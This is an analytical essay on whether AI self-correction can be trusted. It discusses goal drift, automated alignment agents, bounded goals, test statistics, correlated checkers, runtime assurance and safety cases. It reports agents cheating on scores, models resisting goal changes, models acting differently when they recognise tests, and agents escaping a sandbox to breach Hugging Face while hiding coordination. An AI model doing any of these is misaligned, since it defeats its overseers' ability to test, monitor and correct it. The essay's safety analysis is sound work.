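Gillen mainly objects to the idea that people and a helpful system would find the remaining faults. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will soon expose leaks and poor handling, but after that they will reveal nothing new, and the builder will need a theory of how storms and rust differ from conditions on the lake. An AI faces the equivalent of the storm once it has carried out many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about its own motives.

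Training can make the problem worse. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train the system against examples of it, but this may teach the system to pass the test without changing whatever produced the behaviour. Developers would then no longer see the failures that showed them something was wrong.

In one of Gillen's examples, a system behaves well because it seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but it consults this overseer only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As the system learns, such matters become rarer, until it stops consulting the overseer at all. Tests of the early system would show nothing wrong. Even an honest system might not be able to warn anyone, since it would be guessing about its own future, like the researchers.

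A commenter asked why a system couldn't report a problem when it starts to run into it, before the problem takes hold. Gillen agreed that this could happen if the change is gradual, as it might be with the imagined overseer, but he thinks many of these changes would be sudden, as when someone notices that they no longer endorse a habit. Another commenter replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that those who lose their religious faith usually do so in stages. The width of the basin may depend on who is right, because a system would have time to report a gradual change. Both sides argue from human psychology, which is weak evidence about future AI systems.

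Gillen concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later, and he acknowledges that this could overstate the risk if the imagined flaws are implausible. He also accepts that better tools for examining a model's internal state would catch more faults, though he expects the benefit to level off quickly. His argument gives good reason to doubt that passing tests is enough, but much less reason to be nearly certain of failure. Shao and colleagues' self-improving agents do at least show that a system can lose a good behavior that its feedback loop doesn't measure.

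### Repairing faults that people have specified

The optimistic argument has stronger support when someone has already identified the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to retrain language models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

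For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on three to five benchmarks. For example, going from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

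For every failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failure in almost all of the simulated conversations the researchers used as a final test. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best methods did better than the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

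In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the closest the study comes to Christiano's picture of one system helping to align a more capable one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

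Chen and colleagues chose the failures, described each one to the agents, selected and checked the benchmarks, and decided what counted as success. Fixed rules and judge models did the scoring. Because the agents were given a score that already measured the fault, the study tested whether they could repair it, not whether they would have recognised sycophancy as a fault if nobody had listed it. The unseen benchmark doesn't test this either, because it contains new questions about the same fault. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they discuss unknown failures, where agents would have no benchmark to improve on. The agents were also repairing other models, so the study can't show whether a system would repair its own goals.

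Repairing one failure can worsen another, so when agents worked on all ten failures together, the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. This test would miss a failure that nobody has measured, such as the slowly growing resistance in the earlier example.

The researchers' monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor could catch them because the researchers had written down what the agents were not allowed to do.

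*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe, and describes how it could go wrong even without cheating. Some of the work, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about a more capable system, has no clear standard of success, and people judge it badly. Training agents on human approval will remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they miss.

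Agents that share a model may also share blind spots. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of the faults get past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 10% do. In most fields, later experience exposes such a mistake, but a falsely reassuring assessment of an AI system could put a misaligned system into use before anyone noticed. That system might then help to assess its successor, and the chain of successors would pass on the error instead of the improvements Christiano hopes for.

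### Bounded goals

If nobody can be sure of finding every wrong goal, designers can try to make wrong goals less harmful. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes goals modelled on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, water and other needs within a healthy range. Too much food is harmful, just as too little is, and extra food can't make up for a lack of water. The agent's score would be something like

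−Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the current level of need i, sᵢ is its set point, and wᵢ is its importance. Suppose the agent needs 10 units each of food and water, with equal weights of 1. An agent that maximised the total would see no difference between 10 of each and 20 units of food with no water. Under the squared score, the balanced outcome gets 0 and the unbalanced one −200.

An agent that has met its targets can stop acting, whereas a maximiser always has more to do. Pihlakas argues that this also makes the agent easier to interrupt and correct. It expects its set points to change, so it has little reason to plan far ahead or resist changes to them.

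The squared score doesn't produce this willingness by itself. Suppose an agent wants to keep a room at 20 °C and someone plans to change its set point to 25. Judged by its present goal, a room at 25 °C scores −25, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change, just as Omohundro would predict. Pihlakas has to add the acceptance of new targets as a separate requirement, and it appears in his own list of nine difficulties:

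| Difficulty | Why it is hard |
| --- | --- |
| Timing | An agent that always attends to its most neglected need could spend its time running between food and water and get too little of both |
| Changing targets | The agent should accept new targets without resisting them or trying to bring them about |
| Hard and soft limits | Absolute priority for one goal can allow extreme losses in others |
| Harms at several levels | Squaring makes ten deviations of 1 count a tenth as much as one deviation of 10, so a large harm to a group can look small when split among its members |
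| Several agents | Each agent's corrections may push another away from its targets |
| Interruption | The agent has to finish its work but remain easy to stop, and people may come to depend on it too much to stop it |
| Unbounded goals | Some goals, such as accumulating money, have no natural limit and must not outweigh safety |
| Recurring needs | A need that the agent satisfies today returns tomorrow, so total consumption can still grow without limit |
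| Impossible targets | A target that the agent can never reach will demand all its effort unless it can give up |

A commenter raised another problem, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort mildly unpleasant, so it doesn't bother to build a fortress around them. It could still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the aversion to effort, and the copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips slightly safer. Pihlakas agreed that this could plausibly happen. He replied that a well-designed agent would have several goals, would count the side effects of the copy's work against them, and would remain responsible for what the copy did. But this assumes that the original agent's goals already cover those side effects. Pihlakas also said he considers homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

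Describing such goals to a language model does not reliably make it follow them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models in simple simulations where they had to keep one or more quantities near a target, preserve a renewable resource, or balance several goals. The models clearly understood the goals and often behaved well for many steps. Many then began to repeat their own earlier actions, or to keep increasing one quantity while ignoring its target and the other goals. Some runs succeeded throughout, but a model that had begun to fail usually didn't recover. These results are evidence that understanding a goal isn't enough to make a model return to it. They don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on bounded goals from the start, because these models received the goals as instructions.

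### Restricting the loop

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Seidoh Worley suggests a moratorium on autonomous AI systems without a human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs. An open-loop AI can't improve on the basis of its results, so a person has to improve it and can apply human judgement. Worley compares a nuclear system that launches automatically with one that waits for a person's decision. As written, the moratorium could cover the agents in Chen and colleagues' study.

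Worley lists several problems with his own proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, and people can easily make a closed loop by joining open-loop systems. A language model with fixed parameters may look open-loop but still change its behaviour through its memory. A closed-loop system might also be mistaken for an open-loop one until it was beyond control. People would also keep improving open-loop systems, which could make them dangerous. He guesses that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

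One comment on Worley's essay proposes a narrower definition, in which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the system's output returns to it as input. A chatbot that only rereads its own text would not count. Another comment calls the proposal a non-starter because it trades capability for safety. Worley agrees that it does, and says that most proposals for AI safety policy do the same. A commenter who sketches a chatbot that checks facts and retrains itself on the results also describes a flaw in it. If the chatbot accepted a false claim, it would filter the truth out of its later training data and could never learn it.

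Factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction these controllers can change a process, without requiring a person to approve each change. These limits don't show whether a target is right, but they give people more time to find out. For example, if a thermostat with a biased thermometer could warm a room by only half a degree an hour, it would still take the room from 20 °C to 23 °C, but the people inside would have six hours to notice.

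## What evidence would justify trusting self-correction

Limiting how fast a system can act gives people time to notice a fault, but operators still have to decide how closely to watch. "The system corrects itself" is too vague to help them decide. A testable claim would be that, in a specified setting, the system notices deviations, corrects them, does little damage when nothing is wrong, and stops safely when it can't correct one.

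Suppose a pharmacy wants its AI assistant to review the day's orders each night and correct any mistakes. The assistant's ability to find mistakes and its ability to correct them need separate tests.

| Claim | Test | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It notices deviations | Plant known mistakes among ordinary orders, in a copy of the records | Planted mistakes that it flags |
| It corrects them | Let it finish, then compare each order with the right version, which the tester kept | Planted mistakes that it puts right |
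| It does little damage | Give it orders that a person has checked and found correct | Correct orders that it makes wrong |
| It stops safely | Plant mistakes that it has no means of repairing, such as an address missing from every record | Cases that it leaves alone and passes to a person |

One overall score would not separate harmless outcomes from harmful ones. Suppose the assistant flags 90 of 100 planted mistakes, corrects 70, passes 15 to a pharmacist and guesses wrongly at 5. Its repair rate is 70%, but the remaining 30 include 15 harmless referrals as well as the 5 wrong guesses and 10 missed mistakes, which are not harmless. The third test probably deserves the most trials, because most orders start out correct and corrupting even a small share of them can outweigh all the repairs. The planted mistakes should include real ones that customers reported, because models catch invented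 errors more readily than their own.

The fourth test should also break the checking itself, for example by cutting off access to the records halfway through. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a system fail-closed if it then blocks the action and fail-open if it lets the action through. They record cases without a verdict as "unevaluated", because counting them as passes would make the system look better than it is. Excluding these cases can have the same effect. In one of their side experiments, a Meta model gave no usable response in 1,365 of 2,000 tasks and broke the rules in only one of the remaining 635. They point out that a model that returns nothing might well have failed those tasks anyway.

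### How many trials

Suppose the assistant goes through 600 correct orders and corrupts none. If its true corruption rate were 0.5%, the chance of that result would be 0.995^600, or 4.9%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. The required number of trials grows quickly as the limit gets stricter, and it also grows if the assistant corrupts an order during the test.

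| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Whether 0.5% is good enough depends on the volume. If the assistant checks 2,000 orders a night, at a rate just under 0.5% it would spoil nearly ten of them. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

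A good system can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 45% chance of at least one corruption in 600 trials. The tester will be tempted to keep going until the numbers look better, which gives a bad system extra chances to pass. To avoid this, the tester can either fix the number of trials in advance or use a method that accounts for early and late stopping.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a method of the second kind, which works like a bet that the system is reliable enough. For the pharmacy, the score could start at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.999/0.995, and each corruption multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or one fifth. The system passes when the score reaches 20. If the corruption rate is 0.5% or more at every trial, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the tester decides to stop. The assistant would need about 750 clean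 trials to pass, plus about 400 more for each corruption. When Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated systems exactly on the borderline, the highest rate of wrongful passes was 4.7%.

A pass of this kind is permanent. After the software had issued a certificate, the researchers fed it 340 failures in a row, and the certificate remained in place. This is mathematically correct, because the result concerns the evidence up to the pass. But an operator who took the certificate as a measure of current performance would be badly misled.

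The figure of 600 also assumes independent trials. If the tester writes 30 kinds of order and makes 20 small variations of each, the assistant may handle all 20 the same way. The usual adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With ρ at 0.5, the 600 trials are equivalent to about 57 independent trials, enough to rule out rates above about 5%.

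### When deployment differs from the test

Running more trials doesn't show how the assistant handles kinds of orders that the test leaves out. Suppose a new clinic starts sending orders in its own format, these make up a tenth of all orders, and the assistant corrupts a fifth of them. The overall corruption rate is then at least 2%, even though the test was sound for the kinds of orders it included.

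The length of the tasks in an evaluation can matter as much as their content. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It concludes that evaluations are most useful when they match the kinds of task in real use and how long they run. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a monitor added that could pause the session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Replaying past failures is a sensible test, but it can cover only failures that somebody has already seen.

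A model's instructions and surrounding software can greatly change its behaviour. After its models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI found that their tendency to attack the test's infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If deployment instead raised the rate of a behaviour 100-fold, a rate of 0.5% in testing would become 50%.

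A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the assistant recognises 480 of the 600 test orders and takes extra care with them. Only the other 120 are evidence of how it behaves on ordinary nights, and a clean run of 120 rules out only failure rates above 2.5%. If it recognises all 600, the test provides no evidence of how it behaves unobserved. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

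### Adding a second checker

An obvious remedy is to add a second model that checks the first. Operators often estimate the benefit by multiplying the two miss rates, which is right only if the second checker catches the mistakes the first one missed as often as it catches any others. If each checker misses 5% of mistakes, the estimate is that 0.25%, or 25 in every 10,000, will get past both. But the first checker misses 500 of the 10,000, and if the second misses 90% of those, 450 get past both, which is 18 times the estimate.

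Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption with 18,000 missions, which were small retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent did its part and handed over to another. A fixed program rather than a model scored whether each agent followed its rules, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each of the three pairings.

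| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, by multiplying | Both fail, observed | Both fail, out of missions with any failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.5% |

With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of them. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but most of it remained.

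The last column is misleading about the effect of changing the vendor as well. It makes the change look harmful because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that failed alone in 757 missions, which dilutes the overlap. A fairer measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 for different models from the same vendor and 107 for models from different vendors. The gap between the last two could easily be chance, so the results do not support the hypothesis that a different vendor would help further.

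A second agent that receives bad work will probably fail too, so some of the shared failures must come from the handover. The researchers therefore also ran agents that never saw each other's work. In one such arrangement, two agents running the same model still failed together in about 83% of the missions where at least one of them failed. Using a different model again reduced the overlap, and the vendor again had no consistent effect. But the handover probably matters a good deal. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first, Mistral Small failed as second agent in 5.9% of missions instead of 37.2%, and the published figures imply that it failed in all 33 missions that Grok had failed.

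The second agents weren't reviewing the first one's work, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often a reviewer misses mistakes. Most of the models were also small. The study is strong evidence against assuming independence, but much weaker evidence about how often one frontier model would miss another's mistakes.

Multiplying success rates can also underestimate reliability. When a job needs both agents to succeed, multiplying gives a success rate of 38.1% for two copies, but the actual rate was 59.7% because their failures fell on the same missions. Multiplying therefore understates the reliability of a chain and greatly overstates that of a backup.

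If two checkers each miss 5% of mistakes and we don't know how their failures overlap, they might both miss anywhere from 0% to 5% of mistakes, so an operator can safely claim only that the pair misses at most 5%. To claim a lower rate, the pharmacy has to test the second checker on mistakes that the first one missed. Collecting 100 of those takes about 2,000 planted mistakes.

Estimating the overlap with a statistical model is a risky shortcut. In one simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a standard model matched three agents' individual and pairwise success rates exactly but overestimated the chance that all three succeed, giving 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%. They used the model to calculate a lower bound that should have held in 95% of runs. With 250 missions per run, the bound held in 36% of runs. With 2,000, it held in only 1%, because the additional data narrowed the estimate around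 the wrong number.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complicated system without having to trust it, by adding a monitor and a simple fallback. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the plant while a simple, well-understood one stands by. If the plant approaches a safety limit, the monitor switches to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the plant within that limit.

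Suppose a learning controller heats a room that must never exceed 25 °C, and a monitor can switch the heating off. The controller can warm the room by at most 1 degree between checks, the hot radiators can add up to 1.5 degrees after the heating is switched off, and the thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.5 degrees. To keep the room within the limit however unreliable the controller is, the monitor must switch the heating off at a reading of 22 °C. In the worst case, the thermometer shows just under 22 when the room is at 22.5, the room reaches 23.5 by the next check, and the radiators take it to 25.

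This guarantee requires that the monitor can measure how close the system is to the limit, that the system's maximum speed of approach is known, and that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over. Some of the pharmacy's tasks meet these conditions. For example, a fixed program could take over refunds when the day's total nears £500 and send the rest to a person. But the monitor can't measure how close a reply is to misleading a customer, a conversation can go from harmless to dangerous in a single message, and no simple program can take over a discussion of drug interactions.

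The usual substitute for self-correction is to stop the system. This is mostly safe for a chatbot, but an agent that stops halfway through moving prescriptions between databases might leave some of them in neither. OpenAI's current safeguards rely on stopping. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a system called Control Room can stop further model output in a research task within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project doesn't have to build its own switch.

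Deciding to give the order takes longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August 2026 rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to stop, as it should be in runtime assurance. An hour may be quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

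### Safety cases and monitorability

Test results, fallbacks and the reasons to believe the tests resemble deployment belong in one safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to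 IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Such a case depends heavily on monitoring, and OpenAI's own statements raise doubts about it. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI said on 16 September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας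 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If so, a detection rate measured on one model will tend to be too optimistic for the next, and the developer has to measure it again for each new model.

A company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case is also checking its own work. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

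### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breakout shows what outside detection can add. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to their test. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence of events.

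| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents scanning the internal network. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software server. They take it offline and start blocking the known routes. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
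| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI shows no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and makes the connection. |

The sensors worked at first, since both early alerts pointed to real misbehaviour, but the response to them failed. Staff let the first test continue, and after the second alert they closed the route the agents had used without changing what the agents were trying to do. The agents had also been leaving messages for one another on the server, and the people in charge of the response did not understand how much this mattered.

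The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could trace the attack to its own models because the two companies held separate records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

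OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This replay tested only one fault, and the people who built the new system knew about it. Ruling out a 5% miss rate would take about 60 different incidents with no misses. A new case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

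Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the monitoring missed. A company can't count those from its own alerts, but it can use outside reports to estimate the rate roughly. If outsiders independently find ten incidents and the company's monitoring had already flagged four of them, its detection rate is about 40%. With only ten incidents, the true rate could be well below 20% or above 70%. Outsiders also tend to notice the incidents that affect them, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitoring detects misbehaviour that never leaves the company's own systems.
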